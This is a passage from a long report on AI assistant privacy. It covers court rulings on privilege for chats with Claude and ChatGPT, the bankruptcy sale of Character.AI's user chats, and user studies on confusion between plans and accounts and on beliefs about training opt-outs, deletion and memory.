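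Instructions from a lawyer might have mattered more. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an accountant can when a lawyer hires one. A temporary chat would not have helped Heppner much once he had saved the results at home. Investigators took the documents from his house, so Anthropic's retention period did not affect whether they found them.

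### Should a privacy policy decide what is confidential?

In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Lawfare, 2026), Curl and Kshirsagar agree with the result but think Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Heppner was not communicating with a lawyer. They compare Heppner to someone who searches Google for defence strategies, or talks to a knowledgeable friend, and then passes on what he has learned. Neither would have had privilege before AI existed.

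Curl and Kshirsagar object to the second ground. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so the same reasoning could remove privilege from almost any document a client drafts or stores online. Courts have not usually gone that far. Curl and Kshirsagar cite a 2024 appeal ruling that Google's terms of service did not end a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. They also think Rakoff's reasoning favours people with money. A defendant who can pay a human interpreter $50 to $150 an hour keeps the privilege when she talks to her lawyer, while one who relies on an AI translator could lose it because of a policy that few users read.

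They would have judges ask whether the client prepared the material for her lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether she took reasonable steps to keep it confidential. The variant would still matter, since a judge could well ask whether she had used a temporary chat or turned training off. But her own precautions would carry some weight, which they apparently did not in Rakoff's analysis.

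Rakoff had considered the comparison with ordinary software and replied that using a cloud word processor is not automatically privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* also defends the ruling. The dispute is partly about whether typing to Claude is more like telling someone a secret or saving a file, and it may well feel like both to an employee pasting in a spreadsheet.

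### A plaintiff's use of ChatGPT

On the day Rakoff ruled from the bench, a magistrate judge in Michigan reached what looks like the opposite result. Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco without a lawyer and had used ChatGPT to help prepare her case. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Patti (2026) refused the request because it came too late and the material was at best marginally relevant. He wrote that even if the material had been open to discovery, the work product doctrine would have protected it, because a person who represents herself can claim that protection for her own preparation. He also found that Warner had not given up the protection by using ChatGPT. He described AI programs as "tools, not persons", and someone loses work product protection by disclosing material to an opponent or in a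 way likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

The contrast comes partly from the law each judge applied. Sharing a communication with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, while work product protection is harder to lose. Warner also had no lawyer, so the question of whether a lawyer had directed her did not arise. But the judges also seem to disagree about whether a party's own preparation deserves protection. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) points out that the federal rule for civil cases expressly covers material that a "party or its representative" prepares, and that Rakoff's order departs from recent civil decisions applying it.

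Patti's order does not mention Warner's ChatGPT plan or OpenAI's privacy policy. The terms of service therefore supported one of several grounds for the New York ruling and played no part in the Michigan one. Neither ruling binds judges elsewhere, and other judges in Rakoff's district can decline to follow his, as he did with an earlier decision from that district.

Warner's success may not help the employee much. A question about her pay that she typed before any dispute began would probably not count as preparation for a lawsuit. If she typed it in the company workspace, her employer might not need a court order to read it.

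### Advertisements on some paid plans

The plans also differ in advertising. OpenAI's advertising test included people who pay for Go as well as those on the Free plan. Someone who believes that all paid plans are free of advertising will discover the mistake when an ad appears, but nothing on the screen changes when a provider keeps a deleted chat.

The effect on privacy is less certain. The employee's question about low pay could, for example, lead to an advertisement for a recruitment agency while she is sharing her screen with her manager. The manager might then guess what she had been asking, even though no advertiser had read her chat. This harm is hypothetical, but people on the two plans have already seen the advertisements.

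### The sale of Character.AI

All these examples involve a provider that stays in business. Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. The proposed sale included more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the chats included conversations about self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" and "physician" characters. The chats came with users' IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged.

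Character.AI's privacy policy told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless argued that the policy allowed it to transfer their data. The two positions may be compatible if handing over a whole business is not the same as selling data, but a user who had read that sentence in the policy would have had little reason to expect an auction.

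Users had little say in the sale. The company posted a formal court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), on its blog on 5 November. Anyone who objected had until 18 November to file a written objection with the court in Delaware and serve copies on the lawyers and other parties listed in the notice. Thirty-nine states and the federal official who oversees bankruptcies had asked for a privacy ombudsman to advise the court on users' data, but the judge did not require one.

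In November, Character.AI lined up a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, that had existed for only a few days. The contract required a court order letting the chats move without users' further consent, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). Character.AI's privacy promises in that contract would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made none about what it would do afterwards. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. Oregon's Department of Justice objected that a buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026).

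Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that this was not a sale to a data buyer. It said the new owner would continue the service and receive users' information so they could still open their accounts and old chats. Accounts of users under 18 and their data would not be transferred. The company also said the buyer was committed to its privacy standards. As of 5 December, the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

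A user's age therefore determines whether their chats move to the new owner. But the company can only go by the age it has for each user, so the chats of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult may be treated as an adult's. Someone choosing between Character.AI and another service in 2025 would have had to judge the company's finances as well as its data rules, which is a lot to expect of people looking for a chatbot to talk to.

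### Which differences have already affected people

| Event or risk | Position | Did the plan decide who was affected? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI kept chats that users had deleted | Happened, May to September 2025 | Yes, though Team was treated like a consumer plan |
| OpenAI produced 20 million de-identified chats in a lawsuit | Happened | Yes, and then by chance within the consumer plans |
| ChatGPT showed advertisements | Test began in February 2026 | Yes; Go subscribers were included |
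| Prosecutors won access to a user's exchanges with Claude | Happened | Not on the main ground |
| Character.AI users' chats pass to a new owner | Awaiting court approval | No; age decides |
| The new owner uses the chats in ways users did not expect | Risk | Not yet known |
| A court treats enterprise chats as more confidential than consumer ones | Open question | It could |
| A model reveals something from a chat used in training | Risk | Partly; the user's training setting also matters |

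Most of the listed problems that have already happened involve storage and disclosure. Training, which most providers' opt-outs cover, is so far only a risk. Curl and Kshirsagar note that it is still legally unsettled whether a model discloses a document by memorising it. A user who checks only the training setting may therefore miss the more pressing differences in storage and disclosure.

For most everyday chats, the variant makes little practical difference. If a student deleted a question about photosynthesis in June 2025, OpenAI kept it in a restricted store, but he lost nothing he is likely to miss. People who aren't worried about training may be thinking of chats like this, and they may be right not to worry about them.

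Small risks add up for regular users. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI drew its 20 million chats from a pool of ten billion. Each chat would have a one in 500 chance of being in the sample, but a person with 500 chats in the pool would have about a 63% chance of having at least one sampled. That chat would most likely be a recipe or a draft email, but it could also be a question about her salary if she had typed one into the same account.

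Most chats are harmless, so people also get little practice telling the variants apart. The employee could use the wrong account for years without anything happening to make her notice, and nothing on her screen would have shown that OpenAI was retaining deleted chats.

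## Whether users recognise the variant in front of them

Researchers have hardly tested whether people can tell which variant of an AI assistant they are using. No published study appears to have tried even the simple test of sitting beside people at work and asking which account is open. The evidence is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from research on browsers, social media and other online services where the same problem arose earlier.

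### Asking people which plan they have

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a satisfaction survey of 388 users of seven assistants in late 2025, came closest to measuring recognition. For each assistant, respondents could choose a free plan, an individual paid plan, a team or enterprise plan, or "unsure". Of the 149 who answered for ChatGPT, 76 chose free, 58 individual paid and about 14 team or enterprise, which leaves roughly one who was unsure.

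Almost everyone appeared to know their plan, but nobody checked their answers, and the participants were unusually keen users. Awan and colleagues recruited them largely through Reddit communities about AI and productivity. About 80% used an assistant daily, and more than a quarter were software developers. The result is also less clear for Gemini, where 16 of 90 people chose neither the free plan nor an individual paid plan. The published figures do not show how many of those 16 had an organisation's account and how many were unsure.

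Users may also know which plan they subscribe to without knowing which account is open. The employee could truthfully answer "individual paid" because she has ChatGPT Plus, and then paste her salary sheet into the company workspace because she had signed in to both. People often have to keep several services apart as well, and in this sample 82% used at least two assistants, with a median of three. The quality of the service may not help them much in telling variants apart, since free and paid ChatGPT users were about equally satisfied.

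Other surveys treat the user's plan as background. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their ChatGPT histories and 30.3% reported a Plus subscription. The study might have been able to check those reports against the histories, but it uses the plan only to describe the sample. The questionnaire in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) offered Free, Plus and Pro, with no option for a work account or "don't know". *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a survey of 224 people who used ChatGPT in their jobs, apparently did not record the plan.

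Users may not often think about which type of account they are using. In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), participants discussed who might receive what they told a chatbot about reproductive health. Only two named recipients such as employers, and one of those two was thinking of searches through an "employment-specific account". The others may not have had such an account.

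### One name for several products

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for a consumer assistant, a workplace assistant and features inside Word, Excel and Teams. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertising, reviewed Microsoft's claims about the workplace product and concluded that consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences" between products that all carried the name (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported*, 2025). The difference at issue was that Business Chat, one part of the workplace product, needed manual steps to produce a document in another application. The Division recommended that Microsoft disclose such limits clearly. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but said it would follow the recommendations.

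The decision concerns what the products could do and does not mention data rules. All the products it compared belonged to the workplace suite, so their data rules may have been much the same. The Division also relied on its own reading of the advertisements, and its summary mentions no consumer survey on this point.

It does support the narrower conclusion that a shared name gives people little help in telling products apart. If anything, the problem should be worse for data rules. Someone who asks Business Chat for a PowerPoint file soon discovers that it can't make one, but pasting salary figures into the wrong Copilot still produces a good answer, so the user may not notice the mistake.

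Microsoft has since changed the names again. The version that organisations get without a separate licence, formerly Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, is now Microsoft Copilot Chat. Its data protection stayed the same, but the new name lacks the "365" that had helped to distinguish it from the consumer product.

Microsoft has also added the labels "Basic" and "Premium" to its workplace apps. Chris Menard Training welcomes them in *How to Tell If You Have a Microsoft 365 Copilot License*, because employees had found it surprisingly hard to tell whether they had the paid licence, which lets Copilot draw on their emails, files and meetings. The labels don't indicate how well data is protected, since Microsoft extends its workplace commitments to both versions. An employee who sees "Basic" might well guess wrongly that her data is less safe.

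### ChatGPT Health and ChatGPT for Healthcare

Two OpenAI products have names that are even easier to confuse. ChatGPT Health is a section of a personal ChatGPT account where people can ask about their health and connect medical records or iPhone data. ChatGPT for Healthcare is the version for hospitals. The main legal difference concerns HIPAA, the US law that restricts what doctors, hospitals, insurers and the companies working for them may do with patients' information. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* states that HIPAA does not apply to the consumer product. A hospital that buys ChatGPT for Healthcare can sign a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires when an outside company handles patients' information.

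To connect her records to ChatGPT Health, a patient signs in to her hospital's own portal, and her test results then appear in the chat. She could easily but mistakenly assume that the records' legal protection came with them.

ChatGPT Health has stricter rules than the rest of a personal account. OpenAI shows no advertisements there and does not use health chats to choose advertisements elsewhere. It also says it does not train its foundation models on them, although one passage on the same page adds "by default". Health can use information from a person's ordinary chats, but not the reverse. The data rules that apply to someone's question about a lump in her breast therefore depend on which part of the app she types it in.

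Hospital staff need to know more than the product's name. OpenAI limits its HIPAA agreement to listed products and functions. The agreement doesn't cover the improved memory feature, for instance, which is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare. If an administrator turns it on, staff should not enter patients' information while using it. A nurse could recognise ChatGPT for Healthcare and still break the rules because nobody had told her about the setting.

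Some people think HIPAA protects them even when a product's name has nothing to do with health. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. They kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people especially worried about it. Seven of the 21 believed HIPAA or similar rules covered their chats. One of them had always signed confidentiality papers with her therapists, and assumed the ChatGPT terms she had clicked through contained the same promise.

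The interviews took place in August and September 2024 with participants from an online research panel, so the one-third share can't be assumed to hold for all users. Not all the participants made the mistake. One woman thought ChatGPT or Gemini probably put her data at greater risk than a therapist would, and doubted that any law protected it. Those who made the mistake seem to have inferred the rules from the subject of the conversation. If an ordinary chatbot can give that impression, a product called ChatGPT Health may well give it to more people, but this too needs testing.

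Nine participants wanted chatbots to detect conversations about mental health and respond with a privacy prompt or a temporary chat. One said that a person in crisis would not think to turn on privacy software. OpenAI has built something similar. When someone asks a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT may offer to continue in Health, so the user does not have to know already that a stricter variant exists. But the user might take the offer to mean that medical confidentiality now covers the conversation.

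### The green shield in Copilot

Microsoft uses a green shield to mark chats that have what it calls enterprise data protection, which means its commercial terms apply. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and protections*, the shield appears at the top of the window, beside the button for a new chat.

Marquette University's *What is Enterprise Data Protection (EDP)?* explains the shield symbol to staff and students. They can open the same Copilot website with a university account, with a personal account or without signing in. The shield appears only with the university account, and the university tells them not to enter student information or other sensitive material if they don't see it.

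The sign of danger is a missing shield, so a lecturer has to remember that there should be one and notice that it isn't there, probably while thinking about something else. Microsoft has also moved the shield and renamed the protection it indicates. An older version of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot* puts the shield next to the user's profile icon and calls the protection "commercial data protection". There seems to be no published figure for how many users notice the shield or know what it means.

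A shield may also suggest more privacy than the user has. Microsoft logs the user's prompts and Copilot's answers, and the organisation's IT administrator can search them. When Copilot looks something up on the web, it sends a few words based on the prompt to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, under separate terms. Microsoft leaves out the user's identity and normally the full prompt, though it may send a very short prompt whole. The employee who asks whether she is underpaid could see the shield and correctly assume that her question won't be used for training, without realising that her employer can find it.

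### Work and personal accounts in one app

Until August 2026, Microsoft had separate Copilot apps for consumers and for work. It then began to merge them, first on phones and the web and, from mid-September, on Windows and Mac (Office Watch, *Two Copilot Apps Become One*, 2026). The merged app holds both a person's work and personal accounts. It uses tabs to separate different ways of working with the assistant (Foley, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*, 2026). Microsoft described the shield before the merger, so the symbol may appear in a different place in the new app.

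Office Watch warns that the merger makes it much easier to paste company material into a personal chat. This is a journalist's judgement, not a finding based on a count of actual mistakes, but it is plausible because the old icons, though confusingly alike, each opened a separate app. People now have to check which account they are using in a window they may have opened hours earlier for another purpose.

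The account that gives a person access to Copilot is sometimes not the one that determines the data rules. Someone with a personal Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Copilot can use it on work documents, unless her employer has blocked this. Microsoft says the file keeps its enterprise data protection because she opens it with her work account. It also tells administrators that this arrangement lets staff use Copilot on work documents without a licence from the organisation.

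Suppose the employee opens the salary spreadsheet in Excel through her work account and asks about her pay using the Copilot she buys for herself. The company's protection covers the spreadsheet, and its IT staff can audit what she does with Copilot. If she copies the figures into a chat under her personal account, the consumer rules apply. She pays for Copilot in both cases, so she can't tell from her plan which rules apply and needs to know which account opened the file.

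### When Chrome hid company names

Browser makers have long tried to show people whom they are dealing with online. Chrome used to display a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had passed an extra identity check called Extended Validation. The name was meant to help customers tell their real bank's site from an imitation before they typed their password.

In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), Thompson, Shelton and colleagues tested whether hiding the company name that Chrome displayed beside the padlock on some sites changed what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, 1% of the people using Chrome's standard version saw only the padlock on these sites, while another 1% still saw the name. Each group included millions of browsers. People submitted forms at almost the same rate without the name (43.49%) as with it (43.45%), and were about as likely to let Chrome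 fill in a saved credit card. The researchers found no significant difference in downloads or time spent on a page, though one of the 20 most popular sites got fewer visits.

People may have noticed the name without relying on it. They opened the panel beside the web address on 0.25% of page loads when Chrome showed the name and 0.02% when it did not. Some may have clicked out of curiosity, but the name also enlarged the area they could click by accident.

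The experiment was limited because the sites were genuine, so someone who typed in her card number without seeing the company's name had made no mistake. Thompson and colleagues therefore also showed 1,180 Americans a picture of a Google sign-in page with a suspicious address that ended in tinyurl.com. When asked which website it was, 85% answered Google and 13% identified it correctly from the address. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying the address, some of which emphasised the important part, and found no significant difference in how comfortable people felt about signing in. Many of those who felt comfortable said that the page looked familiar or that they trusted Google.

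Google acted on this research. O'Brien (2019), in *Upcoming Change to Chrome's Identity Indicators*, announced that Chrome would move the company name to a panel that users must click to open. Chromium's *EV UI Moving to Page Info* acknowledges that no single study proves such signs useless, but says the research as a whole justifies the change.

The green shield is a small sign of safety at the edge of the screen, as the company name was, and the user has to notice when it is missing. Thompson and colleagues recommend warnings that interrupt people when something is wrong. Copilot might warn users when they are about to put work material into a personal chat, instead of showing a shield when they are in the right one.

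The two cases differ in several ways, some of which favour AI users. No criminal is imitating the employee's company workspace. She uses the same few accounts every week, while someone who visits a fake bank page may have one chance to spot the deception. Her employer can also teach her what to look for, as Marquette does.

But respondents to the Google survey relied heavily on how the page looked, which is almost no help with an AI assistant. A Plus account and a company workspace are both real ChatGPT, so either will satisfy a user who checks that the page looks like ChatGPT. The browser studies therefore give good reason to doubt that a small badge is enough, but they can't show how often AI users choose the wrong account.

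Providers of AI assistants are also better placed to warn users. Google often has to guess whether a website is an imitation, while OpenAI and Microsoft know which account a user has opened. It is harder for them to tell whether the text a user pastes belongs to the user's employer.

### Price as a clue

People who don't know the data rules may guess them from the price. A subscriber might assume that because she pays, the company doesn't need her conversations. With ChatGPT Plus, she would be wrong about training but right about the advertising test. Awan and colleagues found that 39% of the ChatGPT users in their sample had an individual paid plan, so this guess could mislead many people if it is common.

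Evidence from social media suggests that users may not expect a paid variant to collect less data. *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?* (Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 255 people in the European Union about paying for a platform without advertisements. Although 69% thought that a platform should collect less data about people who pay, only 17% thought that it would. Few expected less collection, whatever their expertise: 13% of technology professionals, 22% of legal professionals and 17% of everyone else.

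The researchers also checked what the platforms did. Two of them opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X, paid for a month without advertisements, and used their legal right to request copies of their data before, during and after the subscription. During the paid month, Instagram removed four of the seven files that served only advertising, Facebook removed five of 12, and X removed none of six. X continued to record events such as installing or logging in to other apps, which it could later connect to an advertisement.

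The sceptics were right about X and largely right about Facebook and Instagram, at least for these two accounts. But that is a small sample for judging three platforms, and outsiders can't verify that a company has handed over everything it holds.

Users of virtual private networks (VPNs) were more inclined to associate price with safety. A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through an encrypted connection to another server, whose operator may be able to collect data about it. Dutkowska-Zuk, Hounsel and colleagues (2020) surveyed 349 students at an American university for *Understanding How and Why University Students Use Virtual Private Networks*. Of the 97 who had used a paid commercial VPN, 52 felt safe or somewhat safe with it, compared with 50 of the 172 who had used a free one. One student interviewed suspected that people trusted paid services "just because of that added price tag",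 and said the truth could easily be the other way round.

The two studies may differ because their participants were comparing different things. Instagram's paid plan comes from the same company as its free one, and that company is well known for advertising. Students choosing a VPN could compare separate companies, and some free VPNs collect traffic for advertisers. ChatGPT Plus is more like Instagram in that OpenAI offers both the free and paid plans. But ChatGPT had no advertising before 2026, so its subscribers may not have seen giving up their data as an alternative to paying. Only a survey of AI subscribers could show which study describes them better.

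The students' views of VPNs provided by a university or employer may be more relevant to a company workspace. Of the 238 who had used one, 127 felt safe or somewhat safe, about the same proportion as for paid services. But of 16 interviewees who had used one, five used it only for university work, for reasons that included fear that the university could track them. Another five also used it for private browsing.

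Some students surveyed by Dutkowska-Zuk and colleagues mistook their university's VPN for a commercial one. When asked which free commercial VPNs they used, they named SonicWall or ConnectTunnel, the university's own service. The researchers do not say how many did so. An employee might similarly mistake a company workspace for her own account. Another student knew that the university VPN was on but would forget to switch it off before browsing privately, and did not mind. Forgetting could matter more with an AI assistant, because a VPN operator usually sees which sites a person visits, while a company workspace may keep every word they type.

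## Whether users know where their data goes

Researchers have studied what people know about data rules more closely than whether people recognise which variant they are using. They have mostly asked about one assistant at a time. Their results show what people believe about training, deletion and memory, but rarely whether people know how the rules differ between a free plan, a paid plan and a workspace.

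Many users say they don't feel well informed. In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026) asked 267 American chatbot users to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement averaged 2.30 for feeling well informed about data handling before starting to use a chatbot, 2.38 for reviewing its privacy policy or terms, and 1.98 for being confident that chatbots handle personal data securely and responsibly. Other statements, including one that chatbots always explain how they use and store information, averaged between 2.27 and 3.08.

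The researchers recruited through social media and their own contacts, and about 61% of the sample was under 35, so the averages may not hold for Americans in general. The averages also reflect how informed people feel, which may differ from what they know. For example, people who used chatbots several times a day felt better informed than others, but they may just have been more used to the product.

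### What people think a training opt-out does

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what users know. The researchers surveyed 211 adults in the UK who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not mention privacy in the invitation. Some people in a pilot had not known what training a model meant, so the researchers put a short definition at the start of the survey. Users who haven't seen a definition might do worse.

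Participants looked at screens from ConvoGenie, a chatbot that the researchers had invented. They based its chat window and settings page on ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot but left out all branding, so that opinions of OpenAI or Google would not affect the answers. The settings page had a switch for "Chat history and training" and options to delete all chats or the whole account. Malki and colleagues asked what would happen if the user turned the switch off, and offered three answers:

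- The company stops training on the user's data, but what the model has already learned stays in it. This was the correct answer, and 114 people (54%) chose it.
- The company stops training on the data and also removes what the model has learned from it. 76 people (36%) chose this.
- The company carries on training on the data. 21 people (10%) chose this.

The second answer is wrong because a trained model doesn't store each person's chats separately, where the company could delete them. Training changes the numbers that determine the model's answers, called parameters, and many people's text affects the same parameters. To remove one person's influence reliably, a company would have to retrain the model without that person's data. Researchers are working on methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, but Malki and colleagues found no widespread commercial use of them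 for large language models.

The 54% is probably higher than the share of people who knew the answer, since a random guess would be right one time in three. The 10% may include people who understood the setting but didn't believe the company would honour it. In their written answers, 14 participants expressed cynicism or distrust towards providers, and one doubted that any technology company's assurances had ever been worth much.

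A more basic problem was that only 61 of the 211 respondents knew before the survey that they could opt out of training, and 15 had done so. In the American survey, about 41% said they were likely or very likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation. The two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions, but the gap suggests that stated intentions are a poor guide to how many people change a setting.

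People may also have left training on because they didn't mind it. About 74% of the British participants were not at all or only a little concerned about a company training on chats. This was the least worrying of the survey's ten scenarios and the most familiar, since 76% had thought about it before. Calo could take this as evidence that many users would accept training on their chats even if a notice explained it perfectly.

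Malki and colleagues suspect instead that many participants understood training only vaguely, as a way of improving an app. Answers to another question give this some support. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training, but 42% were that concerned about a skilled user forcing a chatbot to reveal other people's personal data and chats. This can happen when a model memorises text during training and later repeats it. People who saw the connection could still have been less concerned about training, because it doesn't always lead to a leak, but the size of the gap suggests that many didn't see it.

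*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Participants broadly understood that companies use data to improve their models, but were unsure of the consequences. Those who understood where the data went often described training as a kind of betrayal. If this is typical, knowing more might make some of the 74% more concerned, but researchers could only learn how many by running an experiment in which they explained training and then asked again.

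### What people think deletion does

Deleting chats was the most common of the eight privacy measures in the British survey. Sixty-six people had done it, more than four times as many as had opted out of training. The survey then asked when various things would happen after someone pressed "Delete all chats" in ConvoGenie.

About 76% of participants expected the company to delete the chats permanently at once, and another 12% expected this within days. OpenAI normally allows itself up to 30 days. Another 5% said the company would never permanently delete the chats. For several months in 2025, that answer would have been closest to the truth for chats on ChatGPT's consumer plans, because of the court order in the New York Times case.

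Many participants also overestimated what deletion does to the model. About 43% thought the company would remove what the model had learned from their chats immediately or within days, while 47% correctly said it never would. Answers about deleting a whole account were almost the same. More people seem to have expected this removal from deletion than from an opt-out, perhaps because "delete" suggests that everything is erased. The comparison is rough because the deletion and opt-out questions offered different sets of answers.

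Deletion may be popular because people feel they understand it. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, deletion controls did better on all three measures than a training opt-out, a memory switch or an anonymous chat. The study attributes this mainly to people not understanding what the other controls did to their data. But the British results show that many people misunderstand deletion too. The employee might paste in her salary sheet, delete the chat and feel she had dealt with the problem, but if training was on, OpenAI could already have selected the chat for training.

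*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* found that some participants mistakenly thought they could remove their data by sending the chatbot a message such as "Delete". The mistake is understandable, because chatbots carry out many other instructions and published accounts of how deletion works differ. According to the study, permanent deletion generally requires deleting the whole account, whereas OpenAI promises on its help pages to remove a single deleted chat within 30 days.

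An assistant can also reveal personal details after a user has deleted its memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, tested for this after complete deletion of the assistant's memory, using two set-ups. In one, the leakage rate was 26.7% for ChatGPT, 0.6% for Claude and zero for Gemini. In the other, Replika, a companion chatbot, had the highest rate, at 18.1%, while the rate was 14.5% for ChatGPT, 4.9% for Gemini, 3.1% for Claude and 2.2% for Copilot. Deletion therefore worked almost fully in some assistants and much less well in others, and users could not have told which from the delete button.

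### How long people think an assistant remembers

Several assistants now keep a memory separate from both the chat history and the trained model. The assistant picks out facts from a user's conversations, stores them as short notes and consults the relevant ones in later chats. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. A note that someone is unhappy with her salary could affect an answer she gets months later, even if the company never trains a model on her chats.

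For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China about how they thought an AI assistant's memory worked, with ChatGPT as the main example. A substantial group believed memory ended with the conversation. Some of them opened a new chat when the assistant got stuck, believing this gave it a clean start. Others thought memory was a form of training, so that whatever the assistant remembered about them became part of the model. One participant worried that private or proprietary information might reach other users this way.

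A third group pictured something closer to the real process. One man thought the assistant analysed each conversation, extracted the points worth keeping and stored them separately. Several others said they had no idea how memory worked, and even a participant who did AI research had never used it.

All 18 participants were between 19 and 27 years old, and most had used several assistants. Those who thought that memory ended with the chat may have been generalising from another product, or an earlier version of ChatGPT, for which this was true. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, it is still true of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, which do not use saved memory or earlier chats. A user with this belief can therefore be right about a custom GPT but wrong about an ordinary ChatGPT conversation.

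Confusing memory with training may be the more troublesome misunderstanding. A user who thinks they are the same could turn memory off and assume she had opted out of training. She could also opt out of training and be surprised when the assistant mentioned her salary in a later chat.

Users also get little chance to learn how memory works by watching it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) analysed ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The histories of 766 of them contained 7,051 saved memory entries in total. Only about 5% of the entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember something, and ChatGPT saved the rest without such a request.

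The researchers identified requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they may have missed requests worded differently, though a few missed phrases could hardly account for 95% of the entries. ChatGPT sometimes shows users a message saying it has updated its memory, but the message did not always appear when Zaman and Hoque tried the feature.

They also report that an AI model classified 41% of the entries as containing health information, but about 62% of those were details such as age or occupation that could give context to a medical question. The model rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk. A smaller number were clearly sensitive, including 135 about subjects such as mental health, reproductive health or drug use. Memory could also record a passing complaint as a lasting condition, such as a cough that someone had asked about once.

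The study covers an older form of memory. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a system it calls dreaming, which draws on many conversations in the background to keep its information about the user up to date. Anyone who still believes that ChatGPT forgets when a chat ends is probably more mistaken now than the young people in China were.

### Who people think receives their data

When an agent books a hotel, the user's details may pass through several companies. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, asked 21 people in the United States to draw where the details went. Each participant tried to book a room in New York through both Gemini and ChatGPT, using an account and personal details that the researchers had made up. Gemini searched through Google Hotels, another Google service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from Expedia, a separate travel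 company. The researchers stopped each participant just before the booking went through and showed them a picture of a successful booking.

Participants drew Gemini's role in four different ways. In four drawings, Gemini collected the details and passed them to Google. In another four, Gemini was little more than an interface to Google, which did the booking. Four more participants treated the two as one. As one put it, "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google." The other nine didn't show Google as a separate company and drew Gemini sending the details straight to the hotel service.

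For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew their data going to ChatGPT and then to the plugin, without showing OpenAI separately. They trusted this arrangement more than Gemini's and had fewer concerns about it. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because people usually trust an outside company less than the one they already deal with. Here, involving an outside company meant that one more business might handle the user's details.

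What people already thought of Google may partly explain this. One participant refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's record on privacy, while another was happy to because she knew Google well. Participants apparently didn't think of a company behind ChatGPT, so they had less to distrust. But some may have used "ChatGPT" to mean OpenAI as well, as people often do, in which case their drawings were less mistaken than they look.

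The study has other limits. People might have been more cautious with a plugin from a firm less famous than Expedia. The interviews took place around early 2024, when Google renamed its assistant from Bard to Gemini, and ChatGPT could not complete a booking inside the chat at the time. Both products have changed greatly since then. But someone who overlooks OpenAI's role has no reason to ask about its rules on training or retention, and will probably judge the whole arrangement by whether she trusts Expedia.

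Users may find it harder to know where their data goes with custom GPTs, because anyone could make one and some send data outside OpenAI. For *Privacy Perceptions of Custom GPTs by Users and Creators*, Ma, Maidhof and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people in June and July 2024, from ordinary users to professionals whose GPTs had attracted thousands of conversations. They compared the interviewees' beliefs with OpenAI's documentation for three kinds of GPT.

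A basic GPT contains only its maker's instructions and perhaps some files. The maker can see how many conversations it has had but can't read them. Thirteen participants correctly thought only OpenAI collected the data. Seven thought the maker collected it too, and four of those seven had tried making a GPT or a similar app. One woman who used a GPT to write her CV assumed its maker would receive her city, education and work history. Three others, including two professional makers, believed partner companies received extensive data for commercial purposes. One of these makers imagined software that would scan how he arranged the folders on his computer.

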